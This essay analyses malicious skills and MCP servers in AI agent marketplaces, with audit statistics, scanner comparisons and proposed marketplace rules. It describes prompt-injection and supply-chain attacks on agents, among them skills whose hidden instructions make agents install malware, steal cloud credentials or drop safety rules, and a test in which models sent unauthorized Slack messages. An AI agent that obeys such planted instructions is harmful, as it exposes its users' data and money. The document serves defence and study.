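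The malware was therefore outside the skill, but the skill often included plain-text instructions to install it. OpenSourceMalware found the first of these instructions within minutes of looking. A reviewer who read only the opening paragraph of each skill could have stopped many of these skills.

On February 1, the security company Koi disclosed that it had checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (Koi, 2026). Of these, 335 came from what looked like one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. A few of the others were harder to spot. Two had a working Polymarket search function, with a line in the middle of the code that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search.

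Four days later, Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reported a total of at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts. The account Hightower6eu was responsible for 677 of them and a second account for 390, together 90% of the total.

To publish on ClawHub, an attacker needed only a skill file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Li and colleagues point out that nothing distinguished the twelve accounts from honest new publishers in advance. Their behavior soon set them apart, since few honest developers publish hundreds of skills in three days. Google later limited new extension developers to two items per account, and under that limit twelve accounts could have published 24 skills.

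### The operator's response

OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, several times by email and on social media. Around February 3, it complained that most of the skills were still in the project's official GitHub repository. But that repository is an archive, and ClawHub had already deleted several of the accounts, including hightower6eu, from the marketplace.

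According to Antiy, a notice on GitHub announced on February 3 that maintainers had removed the skills by hand. They had missed some. On February 5, Antiy could still reach 60 skills from one account, which together had 14,285 downloads. (Attackers can inflate download counts, so this isn't a number of victims.)

A report by the security company Snyk, also dated February 5, lists eight malicious skills that people could still install. One was the Polymarket bot from January 27, which was also on the list Koi had given ClawHub. It had been up for nine days, at least four of them after Koi's disclosure. The campaign's skills were very conspicuous, and most seem to have lasted between a few days and a week, which is very short compared with malicious browser extensions.

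Steinberger added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub now hides any skill that three different users have reported. This works quickly, but an attacker with twelve accounts could also use it to hide an honest competitor's skill.

The larger change was automatic scanning, which The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) dates to February. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up on VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the files, and a language model examines what they do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that the scan could miss a skill that uses ordinary language to make an agent do something harmful.

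Blocking a download does not protect people who already have the skill, and OpenClaw's announcement contains no plan for reaching them. The nearest thing to a recall was a free tool from Koi that compares a user's installed skills with Koi's list of malicious ones, but it helped only people who had heard of it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some of the skills set up a scheduled task that stayed in contact with the attackers' server even after the user deleted the skill.

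### Malicious and vulnerable skills

Snyk's report gives a much lower count of malicious skills for the same marketplace in the same week. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills, mostly from a historical copy of ClawHub, and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious.

The three counts are compatible because they measure different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum. Antiy counted every malicious package in ClawHub's history, including many near-identical copies. Koi counted what was on the marketplace at the time of its audit. By February 16, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, Koi had raised its count to 824.

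Snyk also reported that 534 of the skills (13.4%) had at least one critical security issue, meaning that its scanner had found signs of hidden instructions, malicious code or a suspicious download. Most of those skills were never confirmed as malicious, and some may be harmless.

The scanner also looked for weaknesses that an honest developer might introduce. It found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills read material from outside sources, such as web pages or forum posts, where a stranger could plant instructions for the agent. A skill that summarizes the news has to read such material. Li and colleagues cite a separate survey in which 26.1% of 42,447 skills had at least one vulnerability. Neither figure measures how many skills are malicious.

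Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their three critical checks caught between 91% and 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular skills. The detection rate is partly circular, because the researchers had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged. The false-alarm test covered so few skills that the true rate could be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), which would mean almost 150 false alarms among 3,984 benign skills.

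Even careful reviewers have to decide what counts as malicious. Two of Snyk's 76 skills took "no malicious action per se", but they added hidden characters to everything the agent wrote and tried to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. Another study, described below, treats both as attempts to change the agent's goals, but an antivirus program might reasonably flag neither.

### MalSkills: seven registries

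The broadest of these audits, *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), went well beyond ClawHub. It collected 150,108 different skills from seven registries in March 2026 and searched them with its own detector.

The detector first lists a skill's sensitive actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data, and then works out how they are connected. In the paper's example, a skill for troubleshooting remote access spreads its attack over three files. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information, a settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks fairly ordinary, and the theft becomes visible only when someone follows the credentials from one file to the next. Finally, the detector compares the connections with known attack patterns and uses a language model to judge the result.

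The detector flagged 620 skills. Two of the researchers examined each one independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. About 90% of these stole data. The confirmed skills make up 0.27% of the collection, or roughly one in 375. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because nobody checked the skills the detector didn't flag.

About 65% of the detector's warnings were therefore right, compared with 95% on the researchers' own test set. As with extension review, the share of correct warnings falls when attacks are rare, and they were rarer in the registries than in the test set, half of which was malicious. The detector wrongly flagged a much smaller share of honest skills in the registries than in the test set, where it flagged 5 of 100. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the full collection, but it raised 220.

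Its reliability also varied between registries. The researchers confirmed 230 of its 252 warnings about ClawHub, but only 25 of 97 about another registry, Skills Directory.

ClawHub, Skills Directory and skills.sh, three of the seven registries, already ran or advertised security checks. Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on these three and concluded that the checks were insufficient. They are probably right, but the number may exaggerate the failure because some of the 230 malicious skills from ClawHub may no longer have been available to users. The researchers cite both ClawHub and its GitHub archive as sources for their ClawHub skills, and the archive keeps skills that the marketplace has removed.

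Copying inflates counts of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious samples from the archive for their test set, but only 100 remained after they removed identical files. They also tried to use 157 malicious skills from an earlier study, but could retrieve only 57. When they ran that study's scanner on the 57, it detected six.

The same detector found between 70 and 95 of the 100 malicious skills in the test set, depending on which language model it used. A marketplace that changes the model behind its scanner should test the scanner again.

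### Three scanners on the same skills

ClawHub later added more scanners. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenClaw and some for the chipmaker NVIDIA, examined whether three of the scanners agreed on 67,453 skills that were public on May 31, 2026. VirusTotal mostly checks a skill's files for known malware. A static analyzer searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as a command that deletes files. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do.

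At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, more than half. All three flagged only 468, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. For any two scanners, no more than 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

The 10.4% overlap between SkillSpector and the static analyzer understates how much they agree, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analyzer only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434, the overlap would have been just 13.5%. It flagged 3,511 of them, or 79%.

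Some of that overlap is luck, because a scanner that flags half of all skills will flag about half of any list. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For this pair, *p*ₒ is 0.551 and *p*ₑ is 0.511, so kappa is about 0.08. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

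VirusTotal and the static analyzer are a better example of disagreement. They flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434, so their lists could have been mostly the same. Only 586 skills were on both lists, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each scanner examines. ClawHub's own system, which combines the scanners' results with other information, classified 206 skills as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious skills and 13% of the suspicious ones, while SkillSpector had flagged 7% of the malicious skills and 75% of the suspicious ones. A marketplace that relied on either scanner alone would miss most of one group.

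These final verdicts also came from a language model, so the study can't show which scanner was right. The "suspicious" category is also broad. It includes a skill for controlling Roku televisions, made by a known OpenClaw maintainer, because the skill didn't properly disclose that it could also take commands through Telegram. The "malicious" category includes a browser tool openly advertised as a way to get around tests for bots, which might harm websites but not necessarily the person who installs it.

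### Detectors tested on known attacks

To measure how many attacks a detector misses, researchers need skills they already know are malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,944 of them. Of these, 703 came from ClawHub and its mirrors, 27 came from the test files of existing tools, and a language model generated the other 3,214.

The researchers tested each generated skill by installing it for a real coding agent in an isolated environment, giving the agent a suitable task and recording the files it opened, the programs it started and the servers it contacted. They kept a skill only if they observed the intended harm. For attacks that consisted only of written instructions, which may leave no such traces, a second language model judged the agent's answer. A skill also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so not every one of these attacks worked.

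The researchers then ran existing detectors on these skills and on 4,000 popular skills that they assumed to be benign. The table shows results for five of the detectors. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a detector caught, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarms among 4,000 honest skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full mode) | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 |
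| Cisco Skill Scanner (with a language model) | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 |

The precision figures would be much lower in a real marketplace, because half of the skills in this test were malicious. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 0.27% are malicious, as in the seven registries. Sentry's scanner would catch about 266 of the 270 malicious skills and wrongly flag more than 23,000 harmless ones, so about 1% of its warnings would be right. VirusTotal would catch only 58 but would raise about 100 false alarms. Sentry's scanner could still help reviewers choose which skills to examine further, but it would raise too many false alarms to be used for blocking skills automatically.

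VirusTotal's four false alarms probably also understate how often it flags benign skills. The benign skills in the test came from ClawHub and had passed its screening, which includes VirusTotal, so most of the skills VirusTotal would have wrongly called malicious had probably already been screened out.

VirusTotal did far better on the 703 skills that real attackers had published, catching 87.9% of them. Most of the 703 came from two accounts and used the fake prerequisite from the ClawHub campaign. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware this way, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. The campaign had also been public for months, which gave antivirus companies time to add it to their records. Antiy, for example, updated its software after analyzing the skills. VirusTotal might have caught far fewer on the day they appeared.

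Neither recall figure gives the chance that VirusTotal will stop the next attack. The generated skills cover 108 combinations of method and purpose in roughly equal numbers, but real attackers have no reason to spread their efforts so evenly. The 703 real skills show what attackers did in early 2026, but attackers can change their methods once those stop working.

### MCP servers and model files

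These audits all covered skills, so their rates can't be applied to other plugins. For MCP servers, the best evidence on hidden instructions is still Kraishan's search of 14,353 servers, which found none. That search looked for only one kind of attack, so its result can't be compared with the 0.27% of skills that were malicious for any reason, and it doesn't show that MCP servers are safer than skills.

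There is even less evidence on model files. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal also helps protect Hugging Face, but only by comparing each file's fingerprint with those of known files. This works well against exact copies of known malware, but changing a single byte gives a file a new fingerprint, which the lookup won't match. A model file that passes may therefore be safe or just new to VirusTotal, and the result doesn't show how many harmful files get through.

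### Time to removal

The audits contain little information on how long malicious skills stay listed, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, after VirusTotal scanning had begun, and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

One of them, omnicogg, carried the same malware as the February campaign. Its attacker had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters to a text file, and many scanners skip files that large. The security company JFrog had publicly warned about the skill in March. In mid-May, at least six weeks later, people could still download it, and VirusTotal still rated it clean.

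Two others posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used a fake prerequisite, as more than 300 skills in the first campaign had. ClawHub's automatic audit still passed one of them. The fourth skill gave financial advice and told the agent always to use the publisher's referral links, which it fetched from a server. The fifth got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before everyone else. Neither of these needed malware, so a virus scanner had little to detect.

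OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how long this took.

| Case | Time listed | Time after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket bot on ClawHub | At least 9 days | At least 4 days after Koi's disclosure |
| omnicogg on ClawHub | At least 6 weeks | At least 6 weeks after JFrog's disclosure |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | About 4 weeks, 22 days of it malicious | Under 12 hours after Zenity's report |

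The marketplaces can evidently act within hours. But a public warning differs from a direct report, and it isn't clear whether anyone had told ClawHub about omnicogg before Unit 42 did. Even fast removal can leave copies elsewhere. Li and colleagues report that copies of the Paperclip skills survived in other repositories and in catalogues that had mirrored the listing.

Larger studies could provide better figures if they followed up on their reports. Wang and colleagues reported all 400 malicious skills and were still waiting for the registries to confirm them when they published. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes attacks that people could still install from three marketplaces. The team told the marketplaces about every confirmed case and where in the skill the attack was, but doesn't report what happened next. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) had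 not yet reported the skills its model flagged, because the team wanted people to check the verdicts first. Waiting is fair to developers, but any flagged skill that is malicious stays up in the meantime.

The marketplaces are also too young for a fair comparison with the extension stores. Malware in the Chrome store stayed listed for a median of 282 days. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, so no skill could have been listed that long before July 2026. An average calculated in May 2026 would have missed the slowest cases, because it would have included only the malicious skills that marketplaces had already found.

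Most audits also check each skill only once. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from January 2026 in which a skill's script required a Python package without specifying a version. The package was harmless or didn't exist yet when the skill was published, so an audit that day would correctly have found nothing, but the attacker could upload a malicious version later.

Researchers learned how long bad extensions stay in the Chrome store by visiting it every day for four years. ClawHub already scans every active skill daily, so OpenClaw may well have the records to work out how long each malicious skill was available before it was blocked. If OpenClaw published the dates each one became available and was blocked, outsiders could make the same measurement without waiting four years.

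## Rules that do not depend on the first check

Many of the worst cases so far involved a plugin or extension that changed after approval or stayed in use after someone had recognized it as harmful. A stricter first check would have done little to prevent either problem. The rules below apply when a plugin changes or when someone finds that it does harm.

### Review after a change

A marketplace can save a fingerprint of each plugin's description and permissions when it approves them. If the fingerprint changes, the approval lapses until the marketplace checks the plugin again. OpenAI's daily scan of tool definitions works much like this. The official MCP registry can't do this because it doesn't record tools. Kraishan recommends that the registry start recording them and publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form.

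Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of that registry from late April to late July 2026, when it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. In the last month, about 39 registry descriptions changed per day, which is a light load for a reviewer. Bharti also tested whether a marketplace could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often before. Rechecking 5% of the servers this way caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, but only about 10% of all servers whose descriptions changed. Few servers had changed before, and about half of the changes came from new arrivals.

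Bharti therefore recommends checking a description whenever it changes and rechecking the whole catalogue on a schedule. The time this takes is no longer a good reason to check a plugin only once. Checking 19,000 servers every week means about 2,700 checks a day. The AI reviewer that Gandhi and colleagues built read the instructions of 1,553 skills in 55 minutes, so 2,700 would take it roughly an hour and a half, plus some time to verify its warnings.

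The checks have to be prompt. Kraishan found that, among servers that changed their registry entry at all, the median server made its first change on the day it was published. The scanner must also read current data. Bharti's scanner had 747 verdicts, 4% of the total, about descriptions no longer online. Half of these were already out of date when issued because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

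Like OpenAI's scan, this rule does nothing if only the program behind the description changes.

### Pinning and renewed consent

An agent can pin a skill by storing its cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes with any edit to the files) when the user approves it, then refusing to load any other version until the user agrees. Pinning would have protected anyone who installed the fake Paperclip skills in the six days before they became malicious, but not people who installed them afterwards.

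Pinning also keeps out security fixes. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. When projects pinned the packages they used directly, they ended up with more outdated and vulnerable software. Pinning even increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more packages, because of how npm chooses the versions of indirect packages, which remain free to change.

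A typical skill is far smaller than that, but the same weakness applies if its script downloads a package without specifying an exact version. A useful pin has to cover everything the skill loads. He and colleagues found that coordinated pinning worked better. If 100 important npm packages pinned their dependencies, a malicious update would spread nearly 30% less on average, and up to 75% less if npm let packages pass their complete lists of pinned dependencies on to their users.

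A user of a remote server can pin its tool definitions and address but not its program. Chen and colleagues propose pinning the server's behavior instead. The marketplace records how a trusted server answers a set of test requests, then later resends a secret selection of them and compares the answers. In a trial with an agent whose tools had been swapped for impostors, these checks reduced the number of corrupted tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. Two impostors passed every time because none of the stored requests tested what had changed.

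Developers change their tools so often that asking users to renew consent after every change would burden them. At the rate measured in *MCPEvol-Bench*, a user with 20 tools would eventually get about 11 notices, nearly all of them about harmless changes. It would be better to ask only when a plugin requests new access or starts sending data to a new place. Kraishan suggests also asking when a plugin moves to a different host, and software can check the other changes.

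### Staged release

Automatic updates can deliver a harmful version to every user within hours. Chrome lets developers release an update to a percentage of users first, but only for extensions with more than 10,000 users. This is optional, so an attacker could send the update to everyone at once. To protect users from a malicious developer, the marketplace has to require staged releases. If Google had limited every update to 5% of users on the first day, the attackers who took over Cyberhaven's extension would have reached about 20,000 people instead of up to 400,000.

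The stages would also have to cover new users. According to Google's documentation, quoted in *Clarification on Updating `deployPercentage` Without Triggering Review* (Topciu, 2024), anyone who newly installs an extension gets the latest version, whatever the deployment percentage.

Package managers have recently added a simpler version of this rule, a waiting period or "cooldown" before software accepts a new release. The best evidence for it comes from William Woodruff, who examined ten attacks on software packages. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight had an attack window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. Seven days is also the usual choice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects that used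 GitHub's update tool, and security was the main motive.

A one-week waiting period would not have been long enough to catch the harmful code in Save Image as Type, which went unnoticed for about three and a half months. A waiting period is only useful if somebody checks the code during it, and people watch popular packages much more closely than browser extensions.

This is also the main objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, which argues that users who wait rely on other people to install the update first and suffer the consequences. The objection is partly right. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a developer tool, and npm removed them within about five hours, but according to *Dependency cooldowns*, thousands of developers had already lost keys and passwords. But scanners and researchers can find an attack without becoming victims, so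 a marketplace could give them each update at the start of the waiting period and release it to users at the end.

Staged rollouts make urgent repairs harder. In *Staged rollout to 5%*, Brunot (2026) planned to release a major new version to 5% of users and asked whether the other 95% could still get a fix for the old one. Brunot read Google's rules as ruling this out. Other adjustments are easier. According to Google's *Introducing a new Chrome Web Store API*, developers can change the percentage without another review. Google's *Version rollbacks in the Chrome Web Store Developer Dashboard* explains that they can also return to an earlier version, which Chrome delivers as an ordinary update under a new version number. Marketplaces that require staged rollouts would need to let developers fix the old version while the new one is still rolling out.

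### New owners

When a plugin is sold, its users should hear about it, and the marketplace should review the new owner's first update as if it were a new plugin. Automatic updates could pause until that review ends. QuickLens is the clearest case for this rule, because the store page listed its new owner 16 days before the harmful update.

Chaudhry and colleagues found that 20% of the Chrome extensions removed for malware had changed their developer's name at some point, compared with 11% of all extensions. But a name change is weak evidence of bad intent, because only 235 of the 23,033 extensions that changed the name, or about 1%, were malware. Some of the name changes will also have been rebranding rather than sales. A name change therefore justifies a closer look at the next update but not a suspension.

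The rule is easy to evade, because a buyer can take over the seller's account or buy the whole company and keep the same name. Marketplaces can require sellers to report such deals, and a failure to report would at least give the marketplace a clear reason to remove the plugin later. Honest buyers face a delay when they may want to fix a neglected product.

### Copies and shared warnings

Once a marketplace has found a plugin to be malicious, it should search the rest of its catalogue for near-copies. Hsu and colleagues showed that comparing code could find them, but the main difficulty is that accurate comparison is slow. Chaudhry and colleagues needed about ten days to compute exact differences for 190 pairs of extensions, or about 75 minutes per pair. At that rate, comparing one bad extension with the 200,000 in the Chrome store would take 28 years. A store therefore needs a quick, rough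 comparison to pick out a few candidates. It should also search for the same server addresses and accounts, which attackers can't change as easily as the text of a skill.

Other marketplaces need the same information. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes 17 marketplaces for MCP servers with a total of 414,733 entries, many of which must refer to the same servers. If one marketplace removes a server without telling anyone, the other 16 have to discover the problem themselves. Microsoft's store kept some malware for well over a year after Google removed the Chrome version, but it removed five of seven reported extensions within a day of being notified.

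A useful warning would list the plugin's names, hashes, server addresses and harmful versions, and briefly describe the evidence. Names alone aren't enough, because malware developers often use different names in different stores.

A mistake in one marketplace could spread to all of them, and an honest developer might then have to appeal 17 times. A warning should therefore start a review with a short deadline, and the marketplace that receives it should make its own decision. During the review, the marketplace could suspend new installations if the evidence points to theft of passwords or money.

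### Disabling copies and publishing removals

Delisting a harmful plugin protects only people who haven't installed it. If the plugin is a remote server, the company that runs the assistant can block further connections to it. If it is a skill on the user's computer, the agent could regularly download a list of blocked hashes and check the installed skills against it, as Firefox does with extensions. This check doesn't require telling the marketplace which skills a person uses.

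The operator should also tell users which versions were harmful and on what dates, what the plugin did, and whether to change their passwords. If the problem is a security flaw or a broken rule rather than malware, users should be able to turn the plugin back on. Such a system costs little to run, but it gives the operator considerable power.

Public removal logs would help outsiders judge how well a marketplace works, which they can't do now. The Chrome store removes most extensions without publishing a reason, and a listing that disappears from a marketplace hasn't necessarily been removed by its operator. Bharti saw 885 servers vanish from the MCP registry at least once, but only 133 were still missing at the end. Most of those that returned were unchanged, and many had probably dropped out because of a technical fault.

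A log entry needs only a few facts: the plugin and version, the reason for removal, when the harmful version appeared, when the marketplace first received a report, and when it removed the listing and disabled installed copies. Anyone could then calculate the time to removal, starting from either the harmful version's appearance or the first report. The marketplace could still keep its detection methods secret. The main drawback is the legal risk of wrongly calling a developer's product malware in public, which may tempt marketplaces to write "policy violation" instead.

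### A common marketplace

In October 2026, Gandhi and colleagues proposed a common marketplace for skills run by a neutral party. It would apply the same checks to skills from all participating repositories, recheck every new version and show the findings next to users' ratings. Currently, ClawHub, NVIDIA and the skill registry Tessl each provide security information only about their own catalogue. Someone who installs skills from several places therefore has to consult several services, and some skills have no coverage.

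The scanning would be affordable, but it is less clear who would pay for the people who handle appeals and difficult cases, or why the large companies would give up control of their own directories. The scanners on ClawHub disagreed about most of the skills they flagged, so relying on a single set of checks would also leave every directory with the same blind spots. An attacker who learned to get past the common scanner would get past it everywhere.

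Shared warnings and public logs would provide much of the benefit while keeping several independent reviewers. They also seem easier to start, since two marketplaces can exchange warnings without waiting for the rest. Gandhi and colleagues themselves recommend adding controls over what skills do together while running.

### Limiting what a plugin can do

Marketplaces may never be able to judge plugins reliably, so it may be better to limit the harm from a wrong judgement, as that recommendation suggests. The agent would give each plugin only the access it needs and run its scripts in a sandbox, an environment without access to the user's other files. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last point where software can check an action before it happens. A limit set there applies equally to a new plugin, a stolen one and one that has recently changed.

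Gandhi and colleagues give a good example of a narrow permission. They found a Slack skill that sent messages by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A user who had approved shell commands in advance had therefore also approved any message the agent might send. When an attacker hid an instruction in an old conversation, one model followed it and sent an unauthorized message in 2 of 12 runs, and another in 7 of 12. The researchers replaced the skill with one that had a separate tool for sending, so the user could require approval for messages and nothing else. Of the eight alternatives they looked at, only this one worked with their agents and had an approval step that the host enforced.

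Companies can add an allowlist, a list of the only plugins their employees may install. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a page, off by default, where administrators can see which Edge extensions their staff use and answer requests for new ones. Popularity is a bad basis for choosing which plugins to allow. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code.

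These limits leave several things unprotected:

- A plugin can misuse access that it really needs. An email assistant has to read email, and a sandbox can't tell whether it reads a message to summarize it or to steal it.
- Permission to read data doesn't settle where the data may go afterwards, especially when an agent passes it from one plugin to another.
- A plugin can lie. Home Currency could show a false exchange rate without any access to files.
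- Most people have no administrator to maintain an allowlist, and they may approve whatever the agent asks.

Limits are the better protection for plugins that need little access and for remote servers that a reviewer can't inspect. When a plugin needs a lot of access, somebody still has to judge whether to trust the developer with it.

### A remote tool that turns harmful on day 200

Suppose Home Currency is now a remote MCP server with 50,000 users, of whom 30,000 found it in marketplace A and 20,000 in marketplace B. Its tool receives a price, a currency and the name of the shop. The developer sells Home Currency on day 190, and on day 200 the new owner changes the program on the server. The program now saves every shop name it receives and adds an instruction to its answers for the agent to include the user's recent receipts in the next request. The tool's name and description stay the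 same.

| Day | What happens | Which rules act |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | The developer sells the server | Both marketplaces tell users about the new owner and review the server, which is still clean |
| 200 | The program changes | Permission limits stop the agent from reading the receipts; no rule stops the server from saving shop names |
| 207 | Marketplace A repeats its test requests, as it does weekly | The comparison may find the added sentence |
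| 230 | If it doesn't, a researcher reports the server | The time to removal starts to run |
| 231 | Marketplace A confirms the report | A delists the server, blocks connections, notifies its 30,000 users, searches for copies and warns B |
| 232 | Marketplace B confirms the warning | B does the same for the other 20,000 |
| 233 | Both marketplaces publish log entries | Outsiders can see that the harm lasted about a month and that A acted within a day of the report |

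Pinning, staged release and review after a change have no effect on day 200, because there is no new version and the description has the same hash. They would matter if the new owner wanted the tool to request receipts openly, because that would require a new description or a new input, and a daily scan would hold back the change by day 201.

The weekly test is the best chance of catching the change early, but exchange rates change every day, so the comparison has to ignore the numbers and flag the extra sentence. The server might also recognize the tester. Outsiders are in a worse position because many servers require a login. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found that 95% of servers on commercial hosting platforms did, which protects their users but also keeps out independent scanners. A marketplace can solve this by requiring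 a permanent test account.

If the weekly test works, the harm lasts seven days, or 350,000 days of use across all 50,000 users. If everyone has to wait for the researcher, the total is about 1.6 million. If marketplace A doesn't warn marketplace B, and B takes another 480 days to act, the average for the malicious extensions that stayed on Edge, B's users add 9.6 million. In this example, the shared warning prevents more harm than any of the earlier checks, although permission limits make each of those days much less serious.

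### Objections

The most practical objection to more review is that it slows security fixes, and the Chrome store's delays in 2026 show how easily that happens. A marketplace can reduce the problem by reviewing riskier changes more closely. An update that only removes code or gives up a permission could go out after an automatic scan, while one that contacts a new server would wait for a human reviewer. Developers shouldn't be able to skip the queue by labeling an update as urgent, because attackers would do the same.

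He and colleagues argue that many security flaws are hard to exploit, while malicious code does its damage as soon as it arrives. Delaying updates by a week is therefore usually worthwhile, unless attackers are already using the flaw they fix. In that case, a person should look at the fix the same day.

Identity checks are a burden for small developers and dangerous for some. Someone who writes a tool for getting around censorship, for example, may have good reasons not to give a name. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone publish with proof of a GitHub account or a domain, limit how many plugins a new account can have, and require a verified identity only when a plugin becomes popular or requests access to something like email or payments. The marketplace could check the identity without publishing it.

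The most serious objection is to remote disabling, which operators could abuse. The companies that run AI assistants also sell products that compete with plugins, and governments may press them to switch off lawful tools such as VPNs. A developer whose plugin disappears from every computer overnight can lose the business before an appeal is over. Shen and colleagues recommend signed tool definitions and packages that users can identify by their content, which would at least let everyone verify what an operator had blocked. Operators should also reserve blocks without an override for malware, publish each one, and let someone who wasn't involved in the decision hear the appeal. These safeguards wouldn't stop a determined operator, but they would make abuse visible. The power still seems worth having, because without it tens of thousands of people may keep running a program known to be stealing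 from them.

### Duties that already apply

Some of these rules are already law in the European Union. The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, including to companies outside the EU that serve people there. Any service that stores material for its users, which would include most plugin marketplaces, must let people report illegal content and must decide on the reports in a timely way, though the Act sets no fixed deadline. When the service removes something as illegal or against its terms, it must normally give the person who posted it a specific statement of reasons. The Act exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk from this requirement, but not malware in general, so Google's practice of giving developers no details after a malware verdict may be hard to defend in the EU.

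Larger platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions and send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. The database is the closest thing in law to a public removal log, though an outsider may not be able to match an entry to a particular plugin. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt, and this exemption may well cover some of the community catalogues.

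If consumers can buy from traders through a platform, the Act also requires the platform to collect the traders' identity and contact details and to show consumers some of this information. The exemption for small companies applies to this rule too. A hobbyist who gives away a skill is usually not a trader, so the Act doesn't end anonymous publishing.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act mainly regulates software makers. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and also inform affected users. An attack like the one on Cyberhaven would probably have to be reported, because it put malicious code into a commercial product. Developers who carry out an attack themselves won't report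 it. The Act doesn't cover free software developed outside any commercial activity. It covers a remote server only if the server is part of a product that wouldn't work properly without it, so a stand-alone MCP server may not be covered.

From 2027, the same Act will require products, where applicable, to install security updates automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out or postpone them. Marketplaces that pin plugin versions by default will still have to allow security fixes.

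The United Kingdom's code of practice for app store operators and developers, first published in December 2022, comes closest to the rules in this section. Under the code, operators should check updates as well as new apps, remove an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious, and then review the same developer's other apps. But the code is voluntary, and the government wrote it for stores that supply apps to devices such as phones and televisions. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and a remote MCP server does not run on the user's device, so an operator could reasonably doubt whether the code applies to either.
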